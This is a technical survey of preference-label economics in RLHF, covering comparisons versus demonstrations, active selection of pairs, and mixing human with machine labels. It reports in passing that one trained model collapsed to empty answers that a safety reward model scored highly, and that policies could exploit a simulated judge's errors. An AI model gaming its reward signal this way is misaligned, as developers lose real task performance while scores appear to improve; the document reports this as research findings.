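*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) proves that a full set of error-free comparisons leaves less ambiguity about the reward function than a full set of demonstrations, corrections or emergency stops. The paper measures ambiguity as the volume of reward functions still consistent with the labels.

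The proof treats a demonstration as a list of comparisons between the best route and every alternative from the same starting point. A full set of comparisons contains that list and also ranks the poor routes against one another, which demonstrations needn't do. The result requires at least one of these extra rankings to be new information. For corrections, this means there must be more than one starting point, since a correction only compares routes that begin in the same place.

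The theorem is about the number of constraints and does not account for the cost of labels. With 1,000 routes from one starting point, a full set of comparisons covers 499,500 pairs, though many of the answers can be inferred from others. If one route is clearly best, a full set of demonstrations contains only that route.

With a limited number of labels, Larian and colleagues found the opposite order. In a gridworld with two features, demonstrations left the least ambiguity at every budget from 1 to 20 randomly chosen labels, and comparisons came close only at about 15 labels or more. One demonstration already removed most of the ambiguity, so it would be the better choice there unless it used roughly 15 times as much of the budget as a comparison. Jeon and colleagues' comparisons overtook demonstrations within ten labels, probably in part because their learner chose which routes to compare.

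In the rest of Larian and colleagues' experiments, choosing labels carefully also mattered more than the kind of label. On grids with patches of lava, either both routes or neither touched the lava in most randomly chosen pairs, so comparing them gave little information and emergency stops did better. When a program chose both the grids and the labels, every kind of label led to policies that lost almost no reward on new grids. However, the program had access to the true reward function, and a developer with that access wouldn't need to buy labels.

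## Choosing which comparisons to pay for

A developer can also keep labels coarse and choose more carefully which items to have labelled. When collecting step labels, Lightman and colleagues used an answer key to find wrong solutions that looked right. Preference comparisons have no answer key, so the developer has to predict from the models' behaviour which pairs of answers are worth a rater's time.

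### Returns to more labels

Adding more data brings diminishing returns in some parts of training but not in others. For *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained more than 20 models with 9 to 200 billion parameters. When they trained policies on over 200,000 prompts, scores in mathematics and programming rose quickly and then levelled off, even though the reward model's scores kept climbing. Larger policies also gained less from the same reward model. A 9-billion-parameter policy improved by 4.4% on reasoning tests, and a 200-billion-parameter policy improved by 1.9%.

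That plateau was in the number of prompts used to train the policy, and those prompts need no new labels. More labels for the reward model kept helping, and variety in the questions mattered most. For a training set of a given size, more questions with fewer solutions each gave a better reward model. For example, 55,000 labels train a better reward model when they cover five solutions to each of 11,000 questions than when they cover 40 solutions to each of 1,375.

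Adding new prompts can even make a policy worse. In *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), performance dropped noticeably when the share of newly collected training data rose from 10% to 20% or 50%, which the paper attributes to a shortage of good prompts.

### Sending raters the pair that the reward model can't settle

The largest reported gain from choosing comparisons comes from Google DeepMind. Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, trained a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model in a loop:

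1. The current policy writes 16 answers to each of 64 prompts.
2. A reward model with an ensemble of 100 output heads scores every answer. For each of the 120 possible pairs of answers to a prompt, every head gives its own probability that one answer will beat the other.
3. The system sends the rater the pair on which those probabilities vary most.
4. The 64 choices update the reward model, the reward model's scores update the policy, and the loop starts again with new prompts.

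Each head combines a network trained on the labels with a fixed random network. The random networks make the heads disagree at the start, and training makes them agree only on the kinds of answers the labels cover.

A comparison can be close without the heads disagreeing about it. If all 100 heads give answer A a 50% chance of winning, the rater's choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss, but the label provides no information about which head is right. If half the heads give A a 10% chance and the other half 90%, the average is still 50%, but one label provides about 0.53 bits of information about which half is right.

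One prompt in the paper is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of answers was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative was "positive" and "Neutral."

With fewer than 20,000 choices, this system matched a policy trained in the ordinary way on 200,000. The tenfold saving comes from two changes, which the researchers separated by testing four versions:

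| Version | When the models learn | Which pair the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | Once, after all the labels are in | Two random answers from the starting model |
| Periodic | After every 25,600 labels | Two random answers from the latest model |
| Online | After every 64 labels | A random two of 16 answers from the current model |
| Complete system | After every 64 labels | The two of the 16 that the heads disagree on most |

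The online version did much better than the offline one even without selecting pairs, and selecting them added another large improvement. Only the difference between the last two rows comes from selection, so the tenfold figure overstates the effect of selection.

The online versions had other advantages over the offline one. They trained the policy on the highest- and lowest-scoring of the 16 answers, not just on random pairs. In the online versions, Asghari and colleagues also added a small positive constant to the training signal for every answer, which prevented a known problem where online training improves a policy for a while and then ruins it.

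All the choices were simulated. A reward model, based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback, scored the two answers, and the Bradley–Terry formula turned the scores into a random choice. The same simulator then judged the finished policies, so a policy that had learned to exploit the simulator's mistakes would have appeared to improve.

The paper's most quoted claim, a 1,000-fold saving, is an extrapolation. The researchers fitted this curve to the results for each method:

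win rate = 1 − 0.5 × (n/a)^(−b)

Here n is the number of labels, and the win rate is against the model before any training on preferences. When n equals a, the win rate is 50%. As n grows beyond a, b sets how fast the losses shrink. If b is 0.1, ten times as many labels cut the losses by about a fifth, and if b is 0.2, they cut them by more than a third.

A larger b makes the saving grow with the budget. The paper's two figures, tenfold at 20,000 labels and 1,000-fold at a million, imply that b is roughly twice as large for the complete system as for offline training, so doubling the labels in the complete system would be worth about as much as quadrupling them offline. But the 1,000-fold figure compares a million labels with a billion offline ones, 5,000 times as many as the offline runs used. It also depends on each win rate continuing to rise towards 100% along its current curve.

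### A test in which random pairs did as well

Oh, Lee and colleagues reported a month later, in *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), that selection brought no reliable gain. They trained four small models (1.7 to 7 billion parameters) to be harmless, be helpful or follow instructions. The labels came from judges ranging from DeBERTa, a weak reward model, to the GPT-5 family.

Their training method was direct preference optimization (DPO), which adjusts the policy on the comparisons themselves and needs no separate reward model. The policy's own probabilities serve as an implicit reward:

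implicit reward of an answer = β × log(P(answer) / P₀(answer))

P is the probability that the current policy gives the answer, P₀ is the probability that the starting model gives it, and β is a constant. An answer that has become more likely during training therefore has a higher implicit reward.

To select pairs, Oh and colleagues first kept the prompts on which the policy was least sure what to write. Among those prompts, they chose the pairs of answers with the largest difference in implicit reward. The comparison group used random pairs from the same policy, with the same number of labels. These are some of the results, averaged over three runs:

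| Task and judge | Model | Win rate, random pairs | Win rate, selected pairs | Change in general ability, random | Change in general ability, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Llama-3.2-3B | 85.5% | 78.5% | +0.1 | +1.2 |
| Harmlessness, GPT-5-mini | Qwen3-1.7B | 85.1% | 66.4% | +0.5 | +0.7 |
| Instructions, GPT-5 | Qwen2.5-7B | 54.7% | 49.0% | +0.1 | +0.1 |
| Harmlessness, Skywork | Gemma-2B | 73.6% | 72.7% | +0.3 | +0.2 |
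| Harmlessness, Beaver | Gemma-2B | 54.9% | 75.9% | −9.6 | +0.1 |
| Instructions, DeBERTa | Llama-3.2-3B | 80.7% | 43.9% | +1.1 | −9.4 |

(Win rates are against the same model before preference training. General ability is the average score, in percentage points, on seven standard tests. Skywork and Beaver are reward models, and Beaver specialises in safety.)

Random pairs had a higher win rate than selected pairs in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, judge and model, though many of the differences are within the noise. With GPT-5 as judge, Qwen2.5-7B was no better after training on selected pairs than before training.

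Selection helped most when Gemma-2B, one of the weaker models, learned harmlessness from Beaver or DeBERTa. Some runs with random pairs destroyed the model's general ability, but none with selected pairs did. In one run with Beaver, the average length of Gemma-2B's answers fell from 206 characters to zero, while its win rate rose above 70%. Beaver, a safety model, presumably gave empty answers high scores because they can't do any harm. Human raters would be unlikely to make that mistake, so this protection matters mainly when a weak reward model supplies the labels.

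The protection is also unreliable. When Llama-3.2-3B was trained to follow instructions using feedback from DeBERTa, it collapsed with selected pairs but improved with random ones (last row of the table). Oh and colleagues describe selection as a possible way to reduce variance in fragile cases, but say its overhead is hard to justify elsewhere.

Selecting which pairs to label adds computing time. A cycle of choosing pairs, labelling them and updating the model took 181 seconds with selection and 9 seconds without. The extra time is a serious drawback when a model supplies the labels for almost nothing, but it hardly matters with human raters. If the chip costs three dollars an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 14 cents. At the 10 to 70 cents per comparison estimated for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, selection would pay for itself if it saved two labels in each cycle.

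### Why the results differ

The two studies contradict each other less than their titles suggest. Asghari and colleagues measured their tenfold saving against offline training, whereas Oh and colleagues drew their random pairs from the current policy, as in the DeepMind team's online version, so both groups they compared already had the benefit of fresh answers.

The studies disagree on whether selection adds anything to online training, but they tested very different rules. The DeepMind system looked for pairs on which its heads made conflicting predictions. Oh and colleagues' rule picked pairs with a large difference in implicit reward, where the policy already clearly favored one response. If that preference was right, the label only confirmed it.

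The training methods also differ in whether they use a separate reward model. With one, a developer can use one set of pairs to learn what people want and another to change the policy. Asghari and colleagues sent the disputed pairs to the rater, but they also trained the policy on the answers that the reward model scored best and worst out of 16, a pair that needed no label from the rater. DPO has to use the same labelled pairs for both jobs, and a pair that is good for one may be poor for the other. The DeepMind team also tried updating the policy without a reward model and found the results uncompetitive.

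The evidence suggests that learning from fresh answers helps a great deal, and that selection can add to the gain if the system measures its own uncertainty well. The second claim rests on one simulated experiment by a team that had tuned its algorithms by trial and error. Oh and colleagues tested only one selection rule and no model above 7 billion parameters, so their result doesn't rule out a gain from a better rule.

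### Choosing pairs with a large gap in quality

In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) compared several selection rules under the same conditions. For each prompt, 30 open models from 12 families wrote one answer each, and an ensemble of small networks predicted every answer's quality with a margin of uncertainty. Each rule then picked two answers, and a large language model judged which was better. The researchers used these comparisons to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model with DPO and to train a separate reward model.

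Choosing uncertain pairs and choosing pairs with large gaps can lead to different comparisons. Suppose the predicted gap between answers A and B is 4, give or take 1, and the gap between C and D is 0, give or take 3. By the Bradley–Terry formula, A's chance of beating B is between 95% and 99%, and C's chance of beating D is between 5% and 95%. InfoMax, an uncertainty rule, picks C and D because that range is wider. DeltaUCB, one of the researchers' new rules, picks A and B because A's chance of winning could be as high as 99%, which is higher than any other answer's could be.

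| How the two answers are chosen | Answers judged per prompt | Gain from fine-tuning | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 2 | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Most uncertain outcome (InfoMax) | 2 | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Two answers likely to be the best (DTS) | 2 | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Likely best and likely worst (DRTS) | 2 | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| Largest gap that is still plausible (DeltaUCB) | 2 | 12.0 | 33.9 |
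| Actual best and worst, after judging all 30 (MaxMin) | 30 | 11.1 | 31.8 |
| A large Qwen model's answer over a small one's (DeltaQwen) | 0 | 13.7 | 10.0 |

(Gains are in percentage points over the untrained model. The researchers treat differences of at least 0.8 points in fine-tuning and 2 in reward modelling as significant.)

For fine-tuning, a model trained on 5,000 to 10,000 large-gap pairs did better than one trained on 60,000 random or uncertain pairs, which is the basis for the paper's figure of one-sixth of the data. Uncertain pairs were worse than random ones. For reward models, uncertain pairs did no worse than random ones, and the reduction in data was smaller, since a reward model needed about 40,000 selected pairs to match one trained on the full dataset without active selection.

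The label on a large-gap pair is mostly predictable, so the gain must come mainly from the pair's value as a training example, not from what the rater adds. DPO makes the preferred answer more likely and the rejected one less likely. That is useful when one answer is good and the other is bad, and the label is rarely wrong in that case, but when the two are nearly equal, the choice of which to make more likely is close to arbitrary.

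DeltaQwen, in the last row of the table, uses no judgments. It assumes that an answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model is better than one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model, and it gave the best fine-tuning result. A developer who wants large gaps for DPO may therefore not need raters. But the same pairs trained a much worse reward model than random pairs did, and they worked less well with two other fine-tuning methods, probably because every pair compared the same two models.

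Oh and colleagues' rule also favoured large gaps, but it brought no improvement. The most likely explanation is that the pools of answers differed. Thirty models of very different ability produce both excellent and terrible answers to a prompt, while several answers from one policy are usually of similar quality. Oh and colleagues also measured the gap with the policy's own implicit reward, which may have been less accurate than a reward model trained for the purpose.

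### How close a contest should be

The theory of experimental design, which statisticians developed for choosing measurements, gives a way to balance the two aims. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, point out that a world chess champion's win over a beginner says little about how good either of them is. A comparison between two nearly identical answers is no better. In a simple reward model that adds up weighted features of an answer, the information from one comparison is

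(difference in features)² × p × (1 − p)

where p is the chance that the first answer wins. The first part favours answers that differ a lot, and p(1 − p) is largest when the result is a toss-up.

Suppose there is only one feature, with a weight of 1, so the difference in the feature equals the gap in reward. A gap of 1 gives 0.20 units of information, a gap of 5 gives 0.17, and a gap of about 2.4 gives the maximum, 0.44. At that gap the better answer wins 92% of the time, so the most informative comparison here has a likely but not certain winner. With many features, two answers can be very different but equally good, and comparing them can still give a lot of information.

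Shen and colleagues prefer D-optimal design, a rule for choosing a whole batch of pairs together. The chosen batch is the one that leaves the smallest volume of plausible weights, which discourages pairs that repeat one another. On two datasets and with three language models, this rule and a variant that also accounts for earlier labels produced better reward models than the six other methods tested. One of those six was to pick the largest predicted gap, which is the second half of Oh and colleagues' rule.

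Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, argue for labeling pairs whose answers are closer in estimated reward. They want a reward model that predicts the right winner for every pair in a collection. Their rule subtracts each pair's estimated reward gap from its margin of error and selects the pair with the highest result. Suppose the model estimates one pair's gap at 2, give or take 1.5, and another's at 0.2, give or take 0.6. The first pair's winner is already settled despite the wider margin, but either answer in the second pair could be better. The rule selects the second pair, which scores 0.4 compared with −0.5 for the first.

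One constructed problem has d unrelated pairs, all with a gap of 1 except for a single near-tie with a gap of ε. Ignoring constants and logarithms, a rule that follows the widest margin needs d/ε² labels because it spreads them over all the pairs, while Zhao and Jun's rule needs d + 1/ε². With 100 pairs and a near-tie gap of 0.1, that is 10,000 labels compared with 200.

The saving is real only if it matters that near-ties are predicted correctly. A user loses little when the system picks the slightly worse of two almost equally good answers. Trying to predict every winner makes sense for someone who wants an accurate ranking, but a developer training a policy should care more about the mistakes that hurt users most.

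### How many labels to collect at a time

Selection works best if the model learns from each batch before choosing the next, which is awkward to arrange with human raters. Shen and colleagues tried batches of 125, 250, 500 and 1,000 comparisons. With D-optimal design, smaller batches gave better reward models and steadier training. The other methods showed no clear trend, so small batches are worth using only with a selection method that benefits from them, such as D-optimal design.

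With small batches, waiting for raters is more of a problem than retraining the reward model. Shen and colleagues' reward model was a small network on top of a fixed language model, and it could relearn from 10,000 labels in a few minutes. Collecting those labels takes 80 rounds in batches of 125, but only 10 in batches of 1,000. If a labelling firm needs a day to return each batch, the smaller batches take 80 days instead of 10. Asghari and colleagues' batches of 64 would take more than 300 rounds to reach 20,000 labels, which is practical only with raters who are always available, such as users of a live product.

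Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, avoid the wait by choosing every pair before the first label arrives. They prove that a DPO-trained policy falls short of the best achievable one by an amount of order

tr(I × Σ⁻¹) / n

where n is the number of labels. The matrix I records how much an error in each of the model's parameters would harm the policy, and Σ records how much the chosen pairs reveal about each parameter. The trace, tr, adds up the diagonal entries of the product. A selection that halves the trace is worth about as much as twice the labels. Both matrices depend on the final policy, which nobody knows in advance, so the researchers calculate them from the starting model instead. This works if training doesn't move the policy far.

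One test used 175 labels to teach GPT-2 to write positive film reviews. Choosing which prompts to label, or which two of eight responses to compare, gave more positive reviews for the same amount of drift from the starting model. A larger test used 80,400 or 96,480 pairs chosen from a pool of 160,800 chatbot comparisons that people had already labelled. GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting chatbot's answers more often than those of a chatbot trained on an arbitrary set of the same size. This larger test is better evidence than a simulation in one respect, because its labels contained real human mistakes.

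Selection matters most when labels are scarce relative to the items. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated the ranking of 100 items, which form 4,950 possible pairs. Their best method compares items when the result is hard to predict, much as a chess tournament pairs players with similar scores. It needed fewer than 2,500 comparisons on average, and random pairing took more than 17,500 to overtake it. By then, random pairing had covered each pair about three and a half times, so selection could save few further comparisons. A chatbot can always produce new prompts and answers, which may be why Asghari and colleagues expect their saving to grow with the budget.

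### Hard pairs and fallible raters

Most of these experiments used simulated raters that take no longer on a selected pair than on a random one. Human raters probably do take longer, because reward models' predictions tend to be uncertain for long, subtle or technical answers, which people also find hard. A rule that mostly selects harder pairs could therefore use up much of the saving.

Rater accuracy matters even more. If it falls from 70% on random pairs to 55% on selected ones, each label loses so much information that a tenfold gain from selection wouldn't make up for it. If the errors are systematic, selection could make things worse by concentrating the labels where raters are most often misled.

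A developer can try to avoid this by choosing the rater as well as the pair. The survey by Liu and colleagues describes methods that select both together, so that a difficult medical comparison, for example, goes to someone who can judge it. Choosing the rater this way helps only if some rater can tell which answer is better. Deciding whether a person or a model should label an item is a related problem.

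Asghari and colleagues expect comparisons to become too hard for people as answers grow more complex, and suggest having an AI system help frame the question. For instance, a person might check a model's explanation of why one answer is better instead of judging the two answers unaided.

Pairs with a large quality gap will stay easy to judge for longer, but raters will add less information by labeling them. As a policy improves, it produces fewer bad answers, so the developer has to get them from weaker models. The developer can then usually guess the winner without asking anyone, as DeltaQwen does. The comparisons still worth paying for will increasingly be between two strong answers, which raters judge most slowly and least reliably.

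## A small set of careful human labels extended by machine labels

When a pair of answers takes minutes to judge well, a developer can pay people to judge a small number of pairs carefully and use *machine labels*, judgments from a model, for the rest. In July 2025, researchers at Skywork AI reported doing this for *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a family of reward models. They started with 40 million preference comparisons that other groups had posted online. More than 99% of these had prompts or answers written by models, and many of the labels were unreliable, so the researchers mainly had to work out which labels to trust.

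### Eight rounds with people, then none

People took part only in the first stage, which ran for eight rounds. Before anyone judged a pair, a model wrote notes on it: the type of task, whether the question had an objective answer, how controversial it was, what a good answer should do, and a guideline for judging that pair. The annotators then followed a written protocol that required them to check facts with a search engine and check programs by having a model run the code. They could consult chatbots but had to reach the final verdict themselves.

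Each round used the human labels to improve the machine labels:

1. A reward model trained on the machine labels predicted the human ones, and its mistakes showed where the machine labels were weak.
2. For each human-labelled pair, the system fetched similar pairs from the unchecked pool. It fetched eight if the reward model had picked the wrong answer. Otherwise it fetched eight times the model's doubt, rounded up, so a correct prediction at 60% confidence brought in four pairs and one at 90% brought in one.
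3. Several language models judged the new pairs and voted. Their prompts included up to eight similar pairs that people had labelled.

In the second stage, two reward models filtered the tens of millions of remaining pairs. The first was the best model from the previous stage, and the second was trained only on pairs that people had verified. A pair stayed in the dataset if its existing label agreed with the second model and with either the first model or the language models' vote. This left 26 million pairs. The researchers also tried reversing the labels on rejected pairs. In a spot check, people agreed with 86% of the labels the filter kept and 92% of the reversed labels.

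An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven tests, compared with 73.8 for the best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters. Adding the reversed pairs raised the average to 88.6.

The researchers say that people fully verified fewer than 500,000 pairs, but the true number may be much lower. Fewer than 20 annotators together produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week for about nine months, or roughly 80,000 to 120,000 labels in total. At an estimated 10 to 70 cents each, those labels cost between $8,000 and $84,000.

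### What the human labels added

In an early version of the dataset with 16 million pairs, adding 12 million unchecked pairs to the starting set did not improve the reward model. With checked data, training on 290,000 pairs was enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

The researchers also reran the eight rounds without human guidance, using only a reward model and language models to filter the same pairs. The average score was 74.2, compared with 79.0 for the human-guided version, 83.0 for the human-guided version with reversed labels, and 72.2 with no filtering.

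In the first round, filtering by language models alone raised the score by 0.1 points, which could be noise, while filtering by people raised it by 2.3. Showing the language models similar human-labelled examples raised the score by 0.9 points over their unaided labels. That is less than half the gain from human filtering, but the researchers estimate that machine labels guided in this way often cost 10 to 100 times less than human ones.

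They also measured how often each method gave the same verdict as the careful human labels:

| Source of the label | Objective questions | Subjective questions |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone | 75% | 63% |
| People without AI tools | 81% | 76% |
| Models with human guidance | 87% | 77% |
| Models with human guidance and similar examples | 93% | 84% |

If the careful labels are right and the other methods' errors are random, an unaided person's label on an objective question carries 0.30 bits of information and the best machine label carries 0.63. The machine label is also cheaper. But models that learn from the annotators' examples will copy any mistakes the annotators share, and measuring the models' agreement with those annotators can't reveal those mistakes.

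The case for human labels is weakest in mathematics and programming, where the researchers found models with tools more reliable than their annotators, few of whom were experts. A vote of all the judge models beat the best Skywork reward model on the two tests of objective correctness and lost on the other five. So as models improve, human labels may keep their value longest on questions about what users prefer. (Machine labels have a separate limit when the judge is no better than the model it judges.)

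### When a careful label is worth its price

In another experiment, the same annotators labelled three similar sets of pairs with different amounts of help.

| What the annotators had | Gain in average score |
|---|---|
| The conversation and the two answers | 0.4 |
| The same, plus the model's notes and guideline | 1.1 |
| The full protocol, with search and other tools | 3.2 |

The researchers did not hold spending equal or report what each method cost, but a rough break-even point is easy to calculate. If the three sets were the same size and the gain is proportional to the number of labels, a label made under the full protocol is worth eight quick ones, so it is the better buy as long as it costs less than eight times as much.

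The reported prices fall just inside that limit, with a ratio of seven if a quick label costs 10 cents and a careful one costs 70. The reported times exceed it, since 10 seconds and 5 minutes differ by a factor of 30. These prices and times imply pay of $36 an hour for quick labels and $8.40 an hour for the slowest careful ones. If a buyer pays the same hourly rate for both and quick labels take 10 seconds, the buyer should choose the careful method only if it averages less than 80 seconds a pair.

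The assumption of proportional gains probably favours quick labels. If the gain grows with the square root of the number of labels, matching one careful label takes 64 quick ones, and if quick raters share a bias, no number may be enough. But the three sets weren't perfectly matched, since reward models trained on them beforehand differed by up to 0.6 points. If that difference had lowered the quick labels' result, their real gain would be 1.0 and the break-even ratio only about three.

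The model's notes are the clearest bargain in the table. They almost tripled the gain, and the annotator only had to read them.

The researchers suggest budgeting 50 cents for a human label, 5 cents for a guided machine label and 1 cent for an automatically checked pair. In their example, $50,000 buys 50,000 human labels, 500,000 guided machine labels and several million automatic checks. At the suggested prices, the human labels and the guided labels cost $25,000 each, which leaves nothing for the automatic checks. Halving the number of guided labels would free $12,500, enough to check 1.25 million pairs.

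### Human and machine prices

*HRLAIF* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, March 2024) reported that having three people label a pair of chatbot answers cost ¥6.3, while having gpt-3.5-turbo rank nine answers to a prompt cost ¥0.32. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so the machine labels cost about ¥0.009 per pair, or one seven-hundredth of the human price.

The machine labels agreed with human checkers only 58.6% of the time, and their errors weren't random. The model favoured detailed, polished answers over correct ones, and training on its labels reduced the share of answers that human evaluators found satisfactory by 4.6 percentage points. The same evaluators preferred the new answers more often in direct comparisons, so a developer who looked only at comparisons would have missed the damage. A calculation of information per dollar would have missed it too, because each machine label carried about 0.02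 bits, roughly 1/46 as much as a perfect label, at one seven-hundredth of the price.

Li and colleagues then gave the model the correct answers to mathematics and multiple-choice questions. Its labelling accuracy rose from 56% to 80% on mathematics and from 48% to 82% on multiple-choice questions, while the price per prompt rose only to ¥0.35. With this change and some extra training on harmful prompts, satisfaction rose by 2.1 points instead of falling.

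More recent prices vary widely, depending mostly on which model does the labelling. Two 2026 studies of simpler labels show the range. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) covers hate speech in TikTok comments, and *Annotation Quality in Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) covers opinions about particular features of a product or service. For preference comparisons, the most recent figures come from Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026), in *Human or Synthetic?*

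| Label and date | Human price | Machine price | Human price ÷ machine price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot comparison, March 2024 | ¥6.3 (three raters) | ¥0.009 (gpt-3.5-turbo) | 700 |
| Hate speech, April 2026 | 8.3¢ | 0.1¢ (GPT-5.2) | 80 |
| Sentiment, May 2026 | 55¢ (three raters) | 36¢ (GPT-5.2 Pro) | 1.5 |
| Sentiment, May 2026 | 55¢ (three raters) | at most 0.25¢ (self-hosted model) | 220 |
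| Chatbot comparison, November 2026 | $1.30 | 1¢ (open models) | 130 |

One judgment from GPT-5.2 Pro cost about twice as much as one from a single crowd worker, so a developer who needs the best available judge may save little by using machine labels.

### The same money for people or models

Banerjee and colleagues trained three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on either human or machine comparisons, with the same total budget for each. The price of a machine comparison includes writing the prompt and answers as well as judging them. For $1,000, a developer gets 769 human comparisons or about 98,000 machine ones.

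Machine data was at least as good as human data at every budget where both were tested. On helpfulness, machine data brought most of its benefit within the first few hundred dollars and then levelled off. Human data became competitive only at $13,000, where it beat the best machine result for two of the three models. On summaries, human data never beat the best machine result. Training on a small number of human comparisons could also make a model worse. Qwen-2.5-7B's summaries beat the reference summaries 41% of the time before training and only 20% after training on 230 human comparisons. The model needed about 6,000 comparisons to recover.

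The price of human labels is uncertain, because the researchers based it on what another project paid crowd workers in 2022. At 10 cents per comparison, the lowest price in the *Skywork-Reward-V2* range, the 10,000 comparisons in the $13,000 set would cost $1,000. Machine data achieved most of its gain for less than that. The human and machine sets also contained different prompts and answers, so the test compares whole datasets, not just labels. A language model judged the results and might favour machine data, although it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other.

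The researchers also tried mixing human and machine data within a $13,000 budget, and this almost never beat using the better kind alone. When Llama-3.1-8B wrote summaries, every mixture won between 52% and 56% of comparisons, against 59% for human data alone and 72% for machine data alone. The Skywork team used human labels differently, which may explain why its results seem to contradict these. Banerjee and colleagues combined two separate datasets, so the human labels did nothing to correct the machine ones. The Skywork team used human labels as examples for its models and as a test of which machine labels to keep. A small human set seems to help most when it improves the labels on all the other pairs.

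### Sending only the doubtful pairs to people

Another way to combine human and machine labels is to choose between them for each pair. HyPER, a system by Miranda and colleagues (2025), predicts which pairs will benefit most from a human label and leaves the rest to a model.

In *RLTHF*, Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025) instead look for mistakes in the machine labels. GPT-4o labels every pair, and a reward model trained on those labels then scores the same pairs. Because the reward model learns from all the labels together, its scores can contradict individual labels. Suppose GPT-4o labeled answer A as better than answer B. If the reward model scores A well above B, the label stands. If it scores A far below B, the system reverses the label without human review. If it scores A only slightly below B, the pair goes to a person.

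A new reward model then trains on the human labels and the most trustworthy machine labels, and the process repeats for several rounds. In the main tests, each human label counted four times, because the much more numerous machine labels otherwise outweighed the human ones. The rounds used a random quarter of the data, and the final reward model then labeled the whole set.

Tests of the method used two collections of comparisons. People labelled 6% of the pairs in HH-RLHF (chatbot conversations) and 7% of the pairs in TL;DR (summaries).

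| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, HH-RLHF | Win rate, TL;DR |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o, with people labelling a random 6–7% | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| RLTHF, with people labelling a chosen 6–7% | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| People only | 55.7% | 60.2% |

(Win rates are against the same model before preference training, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as the judge.)

RLTHF beat even the fully human labels, probably because its final reward model smoothed out some of the raters' mistakes. Routing also lets a developer buy more detailed labels. If people label only 6% of the pairs, each human label can cost about sixteen times as much for the same total, which would pay for the careful Skywork protocol even if it took several minutes a pair.

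The results on HH-RLHF may be too favourable. Reward models trained on RLTHF's labels predicted 91.8% of the human choices in a test set, but people agree with each other on only about 63% of HH-RLHF pairs. The experiment's "human" labels were therefore probably much more consistent than ordinary raters' labels, and so easier to extend from a small sample.

*ACT as Human* (Lin, Shi and colleagues, 2025) uses a second model to estimate how likely each machine label is to be wrong, then has people check the likeliest errors. On most of six tasks, such as recognising images and detecting irony, models trained on the resulting labels came within 2% of those trained on human labels, with up to 90% less human work. A different model was usually slightly better at finding errors than the model that made the labels.

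All such systems can miss mistakes that the machine makes confidently and consistently. If GPT-4o always prefers the longer answer, a reward model trained on its labels will learn the same preference, and those labels will appear correct. As a safeguard, RLTHF has people check a sample of the apparently easy pairs, but the sample is less than 0.1% of the data. With 50,000 pairs, that is fewer than 50 checks, so an error affecting 2% of the easy pairs would show up in about one of them.

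### Whose preferences the machine gets wrong

Machine labels can also be much less accurate for some groups of users than for others. In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) compared language models' internal activity when processing answers that people had preferred with their activity when processing rejected ones. Fine-tuning the models made the difference clearer on standard preference datasets, but much less clear for preferences from a culturally diverse group of people. The researchers conclude that a model trained on mainstream preferences may be a poor judge for anyone else.

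Galatolo and Beloucif's method needs about 500 human comparisons. A simple classifier learns from these to recognise preferred answers from the model's internal activity, then labels 50,000 more pairs. On HH-RLHF, the classifier was right 57% to 62% of the time, close to the rate at which people agree with one another. A 14-billion-parameter model that judged the pairs directly did no better than chance. Training on the classifier's labels gave better results than training on the 500 comparisons alone, but these training experiments used standard datasets, not the groups the method is meant to help.

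With a larger human budget, the developer has to decide whose preferences to ask about. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, posted in October 2026, studied this with invented user profiles. A small model predicts which of two answers each user would prefer, and three larger models make the same prediction. The expected error in the small model's label is

μ(1 − p)² + (1 − μ)p²

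where p is the small model's probability that the user prefers the first answer, and μ is the larger models' average. If the small model says 90% and the larger ones 20%, the expected error is 0.65. If they all say 50%, it is 0.25. The first pair is the better use of a human label, although the small model is much less sure about the second.

The developer can then multiply this error by two weights. One is larger for a group that matters most to the application, and the other is larger for users whose preferences the current labels represent badly. At the main setting, a user whose labels score 77% gets about 1.6 times as much weight as a user whose labels score 87%.

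Ding and colleagues spent human labels on 20% of the comparisons and measured the accuracy of the resulting dataset. These are the results for their African profiles, where the priority group was a random tenth of the users:

| How the 20% were chosen | Average user | Worst-served tenth | Priority group |
|---|---|---|---|
| No human labels | 81.9 | 77.1 | 81.0 |
| At random | 85.5 | 81.8 | 84.9 |
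| Where the small model was least sure | 86.8 | 81.8 | 85.7 |
| Largest expected error | 90.4 | 87.5 | 90.4 |
| Largest expected error, with both weights | 90.2 | 87.1 | 94.4 |

(Scores are 100 minus the average squared error, in percent.)

Choosing the pairs on which the small model's predictions were least certain raised the average by 1.2 points over random choice, but did not help the worst-served users. Adding the weights lowered the average by only 0.1 points, while the priority group gained 4 points. Doubling the priority group's weight without protecting badly served users sent more than a third of the budget to a tenth of the people and left the worst-served users with less accurate labels.

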